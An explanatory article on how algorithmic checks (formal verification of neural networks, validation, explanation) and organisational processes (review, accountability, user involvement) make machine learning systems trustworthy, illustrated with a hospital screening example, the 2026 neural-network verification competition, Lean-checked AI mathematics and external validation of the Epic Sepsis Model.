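# How algorithmic checks and human processes make machine learning systems more trustworthy, and how they work together

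## What the processes are and what each is meant to catch

A machine learning system is software that learns its behaviour from data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by a person. A person chooses a flexible mathematical function, and a training procedure adjusts the function's numerical settings until its outputs fit a collection of examples, called the training data. The resulting model takes an input, such as a scan or a loan application, and returns an output, such as a label or a probability. Hospitals and lenders use such models to advise their staff, and sometimes to make decisions without staff involvement, so a wrong output can lead to a missed diagnosis or a refused mortgage.

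Reading a machine learning system's code reveals little about how good the system is. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why ordinary software testing falls short. The system's behaviour depends on the data, so the data need testing too, and a model that keeps learning can change its response to the same input over time.

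Verification, validation and explanation deal with the algorithm, while review, accountability and user involvement deal with the organisation around it. Most academic research has been on the algorithm. In *Trustworthy AI*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) argued that work on the algorithm alone could not be enough, because a failure at any stage from data collection to daily operation can undermine the whole product. They also warned that separate improvements may not combine to make a system more trustworthy. For instance, a detailed explanation of an output may disclose data that another safeguard keeps private. Whether the six processes work better together than separately therefore needs to be tested.

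### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system and the organisation that runs it merit trust for a stated use. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system. People can easily trust a system that doesn't merit it, or distrust one that does. For example, a doctor might trust a diagnostic program because it has a handsome interface, even though it misses one tumour in three. Her colleague might ignore a program that misses only one in fifty because it made a conspicuous mistake last week.

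*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether a change in the system would change the trust. If a doctor trusts a program because of its interface, its predictions could become much worse without reducing her trust. Her trust would be unwarranted even if the program were excellent. Good interfaces and good predictions often occur together because a large budget pays for both. Too much trust leads to misuse of a system, and too little leads to disuse.

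A third concept, reliance, means acting on a system's output. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct outputs and reject wrong ones. One way it can go wrong is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, which laboratory experiments have measured. Researchers often fail to distinguish reliance from trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that studies of well-judged trust and studies of appropriate reliance use largely the same measures, such as how often people follow the machine. That can be a misleading measure of trust, because people also use systems they distrust when they see no alternative.

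A sound reason to trust an automated system may do little to raise people's trust in it. In an online experiment, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025, *Formal verification for robo-advisors*) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance of 100,000 euros through an adviser. Three groups had an automated adviser. One read nothing about its quality, another read that a well-known inspection agency had certified it, and the third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed its correct functioning. A fourth group had a human adviser. Average trust in the automated advisers, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.16 with no information, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof, differences that could easily be due to chance. Median investment was higher with the proof, at 65,000 euros against 50,000, but this difference was not statistically reliable either.

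Then half the participants learned that their adviser had gained 10% a year, and half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after the gain than after the loss, a large gap, even though participants had read that the result was partly due to the market. A single run of good or bad luck affected trust more than a proof did. But nobody had real money at stake, and the study material explained the idea of a proof only briefly, so a fuller explanation might have made the proof more persuasive.

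People might be judging something other than the quality of the algorithm. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) draws on research on organisations, where judgements of trustworthiness rest on three attributes. Ability is the set of skills that lets a party have influence in a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which people believe the party wants to do them good. Integrity is the party's adherence to principles that people find acceptable. A later version of the scheme adds predictability, which strengthens the other three over time.

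Under this scheme, a machine learning model's accuracy and speed are evidence only of ability. An opaque model offers no direct sign of benevolence or integrity, so people have to judge these by the company or public body that builds or runs it. For example, a model may be excellent at detecting cancer while its owner quietly sells the patients' scans. Toreini and colleagues' mapping is a conceptual argument that they did not test on users, but it gives a reason to expect that work on the algorithm alone will address only part of what trust depends on.

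### A screening service

An invented example makes the six processes easier to compare. A hospital screens 20,000 people for a cancer, and 100 of them have it. A model estimates the probability of cancer for each scan and flags the 1,000 scans with the highest probabilities for a human reader, who decides whom to call back. The flagged scans include 80 of the people with cancer. The other 920 flagged scans are false alarms, and the remaining 20 people with cancer are among the 19,000 whose scans nobody will look at.

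A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the scans it gives a 30% probability of cancer, about 30 in 100 should show cancer. (Psychologists also speak of "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches what a system can do.) Good calibration helps the reader see where the model is likely to be wrong. Jacovi and Miller give the extreme example of a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time, which can still be useful if its user can tell which answers are right.

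Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. For example, a hospital might buy a new scanner that produces slightly darker images. Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's vision system that was built for sunny scenes but has to work at night or in rain.

### Three processes that work on the model

**Verification** means showing that a system meets its specification, an exact statement of what it must or must not do. Testing can do this for the inputs somebody tries. Formal verification does it by mathematical proof for all inputs the specification covers. In the investment example of Tausch and colleagues, part of the specification reads

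∀x: RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x)),

that is, for every possible client x, if x is averse to risk then the model's recommendation f(x) is a low-risk portfolio. A program called a solver takes the model and the rule, both written as logical formulas, and searches for a client who breaks the rule. It either establishes that no such client exists or returns one as a counterexample. For the screening model a rule might be that no change of brightness below a set size may turn a flag into an all-clear.

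This check is meant to catch violations of a written rule on rare inputs that no test set contains. It cannot catch faults that no written rule covers, so the screening model could satisfy the brightness rule on every input and still miss every small tumour.

**Validation** means showing that a system does what its users need, usually by measuring its outputs on data or in use. According to Adel and colleagues, validation checks whether the system solves the right problem for the user, while verification checks whether the developers built it to specification. For example, checking that a model reaches the accuracy a clinician requires is validation. Usage varies, and Toreini and colleagues call the same kind of measurement verification. In July 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was still inviting comments on its *Outline* of a proposed standard for testing, evaluation,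 verification and validation.

Validation should catch a model that performs badly, overall or for one group of patients. External validation is a harder test, in which people who did not build the model evaluate it on data from other places or times. Jacovi and Miller list three assumptions behind both kinds: the data represent the real process and are correctly labelled, distribution shift is negligible, and the chosen measure reflects what users were promised. Wrong labels can hide a model's errors. If the hospital confirms cancer only in people it calls back, the 20 missed patients enter the records as healthy, and the model's measured accuracy is higher than its true accuracy. More data labelled the same way would not reveal the fault.

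An **explanation** is an account of why a model gave an output, for a developer, a reviewer or an affected person. To provide one, developers can use a model simple enough to read, such as a small decision tree, or fit a second model to describe the behaviour of the first. An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the output. Explanations from a second model are not guaranteed to be faithful.

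Having a person review a model's explanations is meant to catch right answers reached for bad reasons. For example, the screening model might have learned to flag scans that carry the mark of one specialist clinic, because sick people go there. Its accuracy would still look fine on scans from the same hospitals. But according to Jacovi and Miller, an explanation gives grounds for trust only if the user understands the model's true reasoning and already has some idea of what good reasoning on the task looks like. A radiologist will recognize the clinic's mark as a bad reason to flag a scan, but may have no grounds to judge a faint texture that no textbook describes.

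### Three processes in the organisation

In **review**, a person examines the system's outputs and can accept, change or reject them. Departing from the system's output is called an override. Review should catch individual errors, especially those that become visible with information the model lacks. For example, the reader knows from the patient's notes that the bright patch is a scar from surgery, so she overrides the flag. However diligent she is, she can do nothing for the 20 people with cancer whose scans never reach her, because the design of the service determines which scans she sees.

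**Accountability** means that named people must answer for a system's results and face consequences. Most accounts start from the political scientist Mark Bovens's description of it as "a relationship between an actor and a forum" (quoted in *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability*, 2024). The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and consequences may follow. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) names developers and deployers among the actors, and a court, a supervisor or an auditor as possible forums. *LAAF* (2026) holds that accountability exists only when five elements are present: actor, forum, standards, process and implications.

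At the hospital, the head of screening might have to account for missed cancers at a yearly hearing with a health inspector, who could suspend the service if they exceeded a fixed limit. The inspector needs the limit to judge the service's performance, and needs the power of suspension because otherwise the head would only be reporting results.

This process is meant to catch neglect, where a known defect goes unfixed because the people in charge face no consequences for it. An inspector cannot ask about harm that no one has recorded. *Follow the Norm* (2026) lists several other persistent obstacles: so many people build and run a system that no one is clearly responsible, organisations have reasons to withhold information, and people blame the machine, which cannot be held accountable.

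**User involvement** gives the people who use a system or are affected by it a part in designing, correcting or controlling it. NIST advises, in general terms, that a broad set of interested parties should inform the decision to deploy. User involvement is meant to catch systems that solve the wrong problem. Readers could say at the outset that 920 false alarms are more than they can handle, and patients could say how they weigh a needless biopsy against a late diagnosis. But users cannot see patterns across thousands of cases. No single patient's experience would show whether the model misses twice as many cancers in one ethnic group as in another.

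### From the choice of target to the complaint

The processes apply at different stages of a model's life. In *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020) list these stages as data collection, data preparation, the choice of input features, training, testing and use, and stress that each stage depends on the ones before it.

The first decision at the hospital, which comes before all of these, is whether the model should predict any cancer or only cancers that will need treatment. Patients and the people who read the scans have a stake in that decision, so user involvement begins here. Validation begins with the data, when the team checks that the scans come from the right population and that the labels are correct. After training, engineers verify that the model follows the brightness rule and use explanations to check whether it relies on cues such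 as the clinic's mark. They then validate the model on scans it has not seen, and outsiders validate it at another hospital.

Once the service opens, the reader reviews the 1,000 flagged scans, perhaps with an explanation beside each. When the new scanner arrives, the hospital has to start validation again on current images. Then one of the 20 missed patients complains. Her complaint is a kind of user involvement, because it gives the hospital information it did not have. Accountability determines whether a named person must trace her scan, explain the miss and put it right. If the hospital responds by flagging more scans, it changes the reader's workload and the rate of false alarms, so the results of the earlier checks no longer apply.

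### What each kind of study can answer

Evidence about these processes comes from different kinds of study. A proof covers every input within its assumptions, so it can establish that no small change in a scan's brightness will remove the model's flag, but it can't show whether the flagged scan contains cancer. Testing the model on data gives the number of cancers it finds in a particular set of scans. Neither kind of study involves the person who reads the scans.

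To learn whether the flag itself sways her, researchers need an experiment that shows comparable readers the same scans with and without it. Such experiments isolate a cause, but usually in artificial conditions, as with the imaginary inheritance. A trial in a working hospital tests the whole service by measuring whether screening with the model finds more cancers than screening without it, but it may not show which part of the service made the difference. Observing readers at work shows what they do with flags when they are busy. Interviews and workshops reveal their reasons and the needs that designers overlooked, though people can be wrong about their own behaviour.

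An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria, and can establish whether the hospital kept to its limit on missed cancers. An investigation traces one failure, and can follow the patient's scan from the machine to the archive to find where someone could have caught the error. The hospital cannot learn from a single case how often the same failure happens.

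## Mathematical proofs about models and their outputs

To prove that the screening model obeys the brightness rule, engineers would use a neural network verifier, a solver built for neural networks, the kind of model behind most image recognition. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to each sum. The most common is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights are the network's parameters, which are set during training.

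The user gives the verifier a network, a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. For the screening model, the input condition might be "this scan, with the brightness of each pixel changed by at most 1%", and the output condition might be "the estimated probability of cancer stays above the threshold for a flag". A counterexample is an input that meets the first condition but breaks the second, and anyone can confirm it by running the network. The verifier returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists, unless it runs out of time.

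A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, a French verifier, as both sound and complete for networks built from ReLUs. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returned "unknown" for every property would be sound. Completeness has limited practical value because a verdict can take longer than anyone is able to wait.

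### A network small enough to check by hand

Let x be any number between 0 and 1, and let

y = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1).

The task is to prove that y is always above 0.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest method. It tracks only the lowest and highest values that each part of the formula can take. Since x lies between 0 and 1, so does ReLU(x). Similarly, x − 0.1 lies between −0.1 and 0.9, so ReLU(x − 0.1) lies between 0 and 0.9. The lowest possible y is then 0.1 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the highest is 0.1 + 1 − 0 = 1.1. This range includes negative numbers, so the method fails to prove the property even though it is true. The bounds are correct but far too wide, because y could reach −0.8 only if x were 0 in the first ReLU and 1 in the second.

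Splitting the problem at x = 0.1, where the second ReLU switches on, gives a proof. Below 0.1, ReLU(x − 0.1) is zero, so y = 0.1 + x, which lies between 0.1 and 0.2. Above 0.1, both ReLUs pass their input through unchanged, so y = 0.1 + x − (x − 0.1) = 0.2. The true range of y is therefore 0.1 to 0.2. The second case works only because the calculation keeps x as a symbol, which lets the two x's cancel. Intervals alone would give −0.7 to 1.1 for that case, hardly better than before. If the task had been to prove that y is above 0.15, the first case would have supplied the counterexample x = 0, where y = 0.1.

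Each ReLU that could be on or off can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, roughly 10⁹⁰, so verifiers avoid splitting where they can by using bound propagation. This method encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and carries the resulting expressions through the network layer by layer. In the example, the line 0.9x meets ReLU(x − 0.1) at x = 0 and x = 1 and lies above it between those points. So y is at least 0.1 + x − 0.9x = 0.1 + 0.1x, which is never below 0.1. This proves the property without splitting into cases.

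The choice of line affects how tight the limit is. An upper limit on y needs a line that lies below ReLU(x − 0.1). The flat line at 0 gives a limit of 1.1, while the line x − 0.1 gives 0.2, which is exact. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up, and the final bounds can be as useless as the earlier bound of −0.8.

Branch-and-bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem. If they don't prove or disprove the property, it splits the problem in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by treating one ReLU as on in one half and off in the other. It computes new bounds for each half, sets aside the parts where it has proved the property, and splits the rest again. For a ReLU network the process must end, because the network is a linear formula once every ReLU is fixed as on or off. The running time may range from a second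 when few ReLUs are undecided to days when many are.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, in which the organisers ran thirteen tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a pair of conditions and a time limit, such as 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier. The main track had 3,373 problems, grouped into 24 benchmarks.

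A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. At those rates, guessing raises a tool's score on average only if more than 93.75% of the guesses are right. One entrant, SobolBox, tests a network on a sample of inputs, so its proofs are not sound. On a benchmark of 21 problems about computer-generated road images, SobolBox and PyRAT each gave 19 correct answers. PyRAT scored 190 points, but SobolBox scored minus 110 because it also gave two wrong answers.

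| Tool | Problems solved (of 3,373) | Share | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |

The first four tools in the table also took the first four places. A team led from the University of Illinois developed the winner, α,β-CROWN, which runs bound propagation and branch-and-bound on graphics processors and adjusts the slopes of its lines to tighten the bounds. It found 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that came ninth, solved almost half the problems with a quick search for counterexamples followed by bound propagation without splitting.

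The winner's 94% doesn't measure how often verification would succeed on a network that a hospital or bank owns, because the competing teams voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track, and the winning team had proposed seven of the 24. The share of problems solved also varied widely between benchmarks. Three tools solved all 186 problems about a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and others never finished. The winner solved only 38 of 60 problems on a benchmark that its proposer had deliberately filled with slow cases.

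That harder benchmark used networks trained specifically to make proofs easier, and it gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost in exchange for a guarantee. One network classified small photographs into ten categories with 84% accuracy. For 66% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, was correct on 57% of the photographs and provably correct on 35%.

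Most of the networks were small. They ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, and only one network, used in 18 problems, was at the top of that range. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 1,300 times as many as the largest network, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had about a trillion in 2025. The competition included transformers, the design used in language models, but the two in the benchmark devoted to them had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and their makers had reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. These tools are still far from being able to prove properties of a whole language model of the kind people use every day.

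### Rounding errors and false proofs

A specification is about exact numbers, but computers round. In the small network above, y never exceeds 0.2 in exact arithmetic, but a computer that rounds after each step may return 0.2000001 for some x. This looks like a counterexample to the condition that y is at most 0.2.

Earlier competitions tolerated small discrepancies of this sort, so one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample that broke it only within the tolerance, and both would count as right. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the input condition exactly, and they ran the network themselves in one fixed software environment. If the output also broke the rule exactly, any tool that had claimed a proof lost points. If the output broke the rule only with an allowance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample kept its 10 points,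 but no other tool lost any.

Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, because the organisers' own computation rounds too. A proof in exact arithmetic may therefore not quite hold for the program that runs in the hospital. Some tools account for rounding. PyRAT, for example, includes it in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. The organisers can test a counterexample by running the network, but they usually don't know the true answer to a problem, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Because verifiers can have bugs, two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. For one, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built networks from logic puzzles whose answers he knew in advance. For the other, the α,β-CROWN team planted counterexamples that the usual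 search methods tend to miss. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

### Proving the output instead of the model

Programs that mathematicians already use to check proofs can also check a language model's arguments, if the model writes them in a formal language. The checker examines each step and rejects any argument with a false one, so the check works regardless of how large the model is or how often it makes things up.

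In Lean, one such language, a file contains a statement and a proof, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry", so readers first look for that word. Quartz (2026) reported that it did not appear in OpenAI's Lean proofs of ten mathematical results, published that August.

The same method can apply to software. A model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the proof. According to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, technology companies and investors hope to sell such guarantees for chips and for the software in aircraft and nuclear power stations. But a guarantee covers only what the specification states. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order,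 a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, which is easy to leave out because it is so obvious to a person.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Only some came with Lean proofs. By late November, about 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

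Errors came to light within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit with finding the error, while Infobae's November report credits outside experts.

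Outside checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field in the first days. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, perhaps serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof, for which specialist review is the only safeguard. A model can write manuscripts much faster than specialists can read them.

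Some of the results are also hard to understand. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported in late November that mathematicians had not yet checked OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. A researcher whose work is simplified by the result said he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. A successful Lean check would show that the result is true, but mathematicians would still have to work out why it is true.

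### What a successful check covers

When the checker accepts a Lean file, it confirms the statement in that file, which may not be the one people care about. A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared the two and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. In either case, mathematicians who study the paper are not reading the argument that the computer checked.

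A wrong formal statement would be worse than a wrong paper, because the computer would then have checked an answer to a different question. Some of Lean's conventions make this mistake easy. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a theorem that uses it may be easy to prove for reasons unrelated to the intended problem. Contradictory assumptions also make a theorem trivial to prove. Any claim about "every even prime number greater than 2" is true, since there are no such numbers.

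The risk grows when a model also writes the formal statement. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) explains that AxiomProver, a commercial tool, takes a problem in ordinary language and translates it into Lean before proving it. Somebody who knows both Lean and the subject has to compare the translation with the original. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, because the statement and its definitions are much shorter. No checker can do it, because the original question exists only in ordinary language and in people's heads.

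### Choosing the property and judging its assumptions

The hospital faces the same difficulty when it writes a rule for its screening model. A model that never flags a scan satisfies the brightness rule. The hospital would like to prove that the model flags every scan with a tumour, but nobody can write "contains a tumour" as a formula about pixels.

For this reason, many properties in the verification competition take one image whose correct label is known and require that small changes to it not change the model's label. Such a proof covers only small changes to that image, not other images such as the next patient's scan. To cover larger networks and larger ranges of inputs, some tools provide only a statistical guarantee, which allows a small probability of error.

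With language, even the neighbourhood is hard to define. One competition benchmark concerns a filter that should recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Its proposers generated variations of each question, used a language model to turn every variation into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. A proof shows that the filter responds correctly at every point in the box, but a person may phrase the question in a way that falls outside it. The proof also covers only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produces the numbers.

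Other proofs depend on a simplified model of the physical world. For a benchmark on the stability of a small drone, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a network trained to approximate them. A proof of stability applies to this approximation, so an engineer has to judge whether the real drone behaves enough like it. In another benchmark, on object recognition by indoor robots, the input condition covers camera movements of up to a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot will exceed when it rolls over the edge of a carpet.

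Someone also has to keep checking the assumptions after the system is in use. Suppose the hospital has proved, for a set of test scans, that a brightness change of up to 1% never removes a flag, and then buys a scanner whose images are 3% darker. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover a change of that size. Before the staff rely on it again, they have to measure how the new images differ from the old ones and, if necessary, attempt a proof with a wider limit. That attempt may turn up a counterexample.

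## Measuring outputs on data, before and after release

To learn how many cancers the hospital's screening model finds, someone has to run it on scans of people whose diagnosis doctors have already established and count the errors. Proofs do not provide this information.

The easiest way to measure a model's outputs is held-out testing. Before training, the developers set aside some of their data, say a fifth of the patients, and use it only to test the finished model. This reveals overfitting, which Adel and colleagues describe as good performance on the training data that does not carry over to new data. In the extreme case, a model memorises every training scan with its label and can only guess the label of any other scan. Developers need to split the data by patient, because two scans of the same person can be so alike that a model that memorised one can label the other correctly. They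 also make the test unreliable if they repeat it after every change and keep the version with the best score, since part of that score will be luck.

Held-out patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients and are labeled by the same procedure, so a model can score very well on them even if it relies on one hospital's practices or the labels are wrong throughout. External validation can reveal both faults if the outside evaluators choose their own definition of the disease. Subgroup testing breaks the results down by age, sex or type of patient, and can reveal failures that an average hides. Monitoring repeats the measurements after release to catch faults that didn't exist at the time of release.

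### External validation of the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell that sepsis has begun. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 to warn doctors of sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model converts a weighted sum of items in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had deployed it before any independent evaluation (Sánchez 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*).

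*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 6.6%. The model raised an alert (a score of 6 or more) in 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis and 6,128 did not. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

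| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, which was 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who set off none, which was 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which was 843 of 6,971, or 12%. It was low partly because sepsis is uncommon. The model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it, but the second group was fourteen times as large, so false alarms outnumbered correct alerts. In a ward where 20% of patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about a third of alerts correct.

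Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that never raised an alert would be right in 93% of hospitalisations, whereas the Epic model was right in 80%. Researchers prefer the area under the curve, which summarises performance across all alert thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

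Epic disputed the study. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the researchers had skipped the local tuning that should come before deployment and had picked a threshold that produced many false alarms. The spokesperson added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That figure comes from the study, which counted 183 flagged sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, but the hospital would have had to respond to 38 alerts for each of them. The complaint about the threshold is also weak, because Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and changing the threshold doesn't change the area under the curve. The lack of tuning is a fairer objection, because the study measured the model as Michigan ran it and can't show how well a tuned one would have done.

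### Why the staff could not see the failure

Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, as Sánchez points out, so they cannot judge how a model performs across a whole population. Over the study period, the model flagged about 22 patients a day in the hospital, spread over many wards and shifts. A nurse who saw one of them recover without sepsis could reasonably think the alert had been a sensible precaution.

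The missed cases, about five a day, were even harder to notice because they produced no alert. When a doctor recognised sepsis on her own, she had no reason to check whether the model had flagged the patient. The absence of an alert also usually seemed right, since 95% of the patients without one didn't have sepsis. To calculate the sensitivity, somebody has to look up the model's score for every patient with sepsis, flagged or not, and no one on a ward has a list of those patients.

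Some of the correct alerts may also have arrived too late to be useful. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, using scores up to different cutoff times. The area under the curve was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, but 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Also excluding scores from after the first sign that clinicians were acting, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, lowered it to 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss. Part of the drop may be because the model has fewer measurements early in a stay. Still, much of its apparent skill came from scores it produced after doctors had begun to act. A doctor who received such an alert would see it as confirmation that the model worked.

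### Accurate predictions of the wrong target

This is partly because Epic's developers had used hospital billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and had set the onset at the time the clinician intervened. Andrew Wong, who led the external validation, told MedCity News (2021) that this essentially trained the model to identify "which patients will be billed for sepsis". Karandeep Singh, another member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong given its definition of sepsis, but that this definition isn't the one that matters to patients.

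In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented a similar fault in a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. As Sánchez recounts, the researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at an academic hospital. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was, but less money is spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same burden of illness. If two equally ill patients have cost the hospital $8,000 and $5,000, an algorithm that predicts cost well will give the second patient a lower score.

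In a simulation that selected people by illness instead of cost, the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No clinic had made this change, so the figures don't show what a corrected algorithm would achieve in practice. A simple count by race would have been misleading, because Black patients made up 12% of the data and 17.7% of those the original algorithm selected, so it appeared to favour them. To find the fault, the researchers had to compare how ill Black and White patients were at the same score.

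The algorithm predicted cost accurately. A held-out test compares predictions with the label the developers chose, so a model that predicts the wrong target well will pass. Finding this fault requires a separate measure of patients' needs, such as how many chronic illnesses they have.

### The second version of the sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its model that replaced the weighted sum with a large set of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. The new version also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Hospitals can now also adjust the model to their own past records.

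*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned the new version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested the untuned model on 31,951 visits at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. The table gives results per visit, using the Sepsis-3 definition.

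| Model and setting | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Version 2, same four systems | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Version 2, Tufts Medicine | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version performed better than the old one at all four systems in the direct comparison. It also seems to depend less on what doctors have already done. When Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's analysis and excluded all scores from after doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, the area under the curve did not fall. However, it fell to 0.75 when they kept only the scores from before the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis.

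Most alerts are still false, though, and hospitals still need to test the model locally. To catch 60% of cases, one of the four systems had to set its alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The new model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the system. Adoption has been slow. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, and 95 were using version 2.

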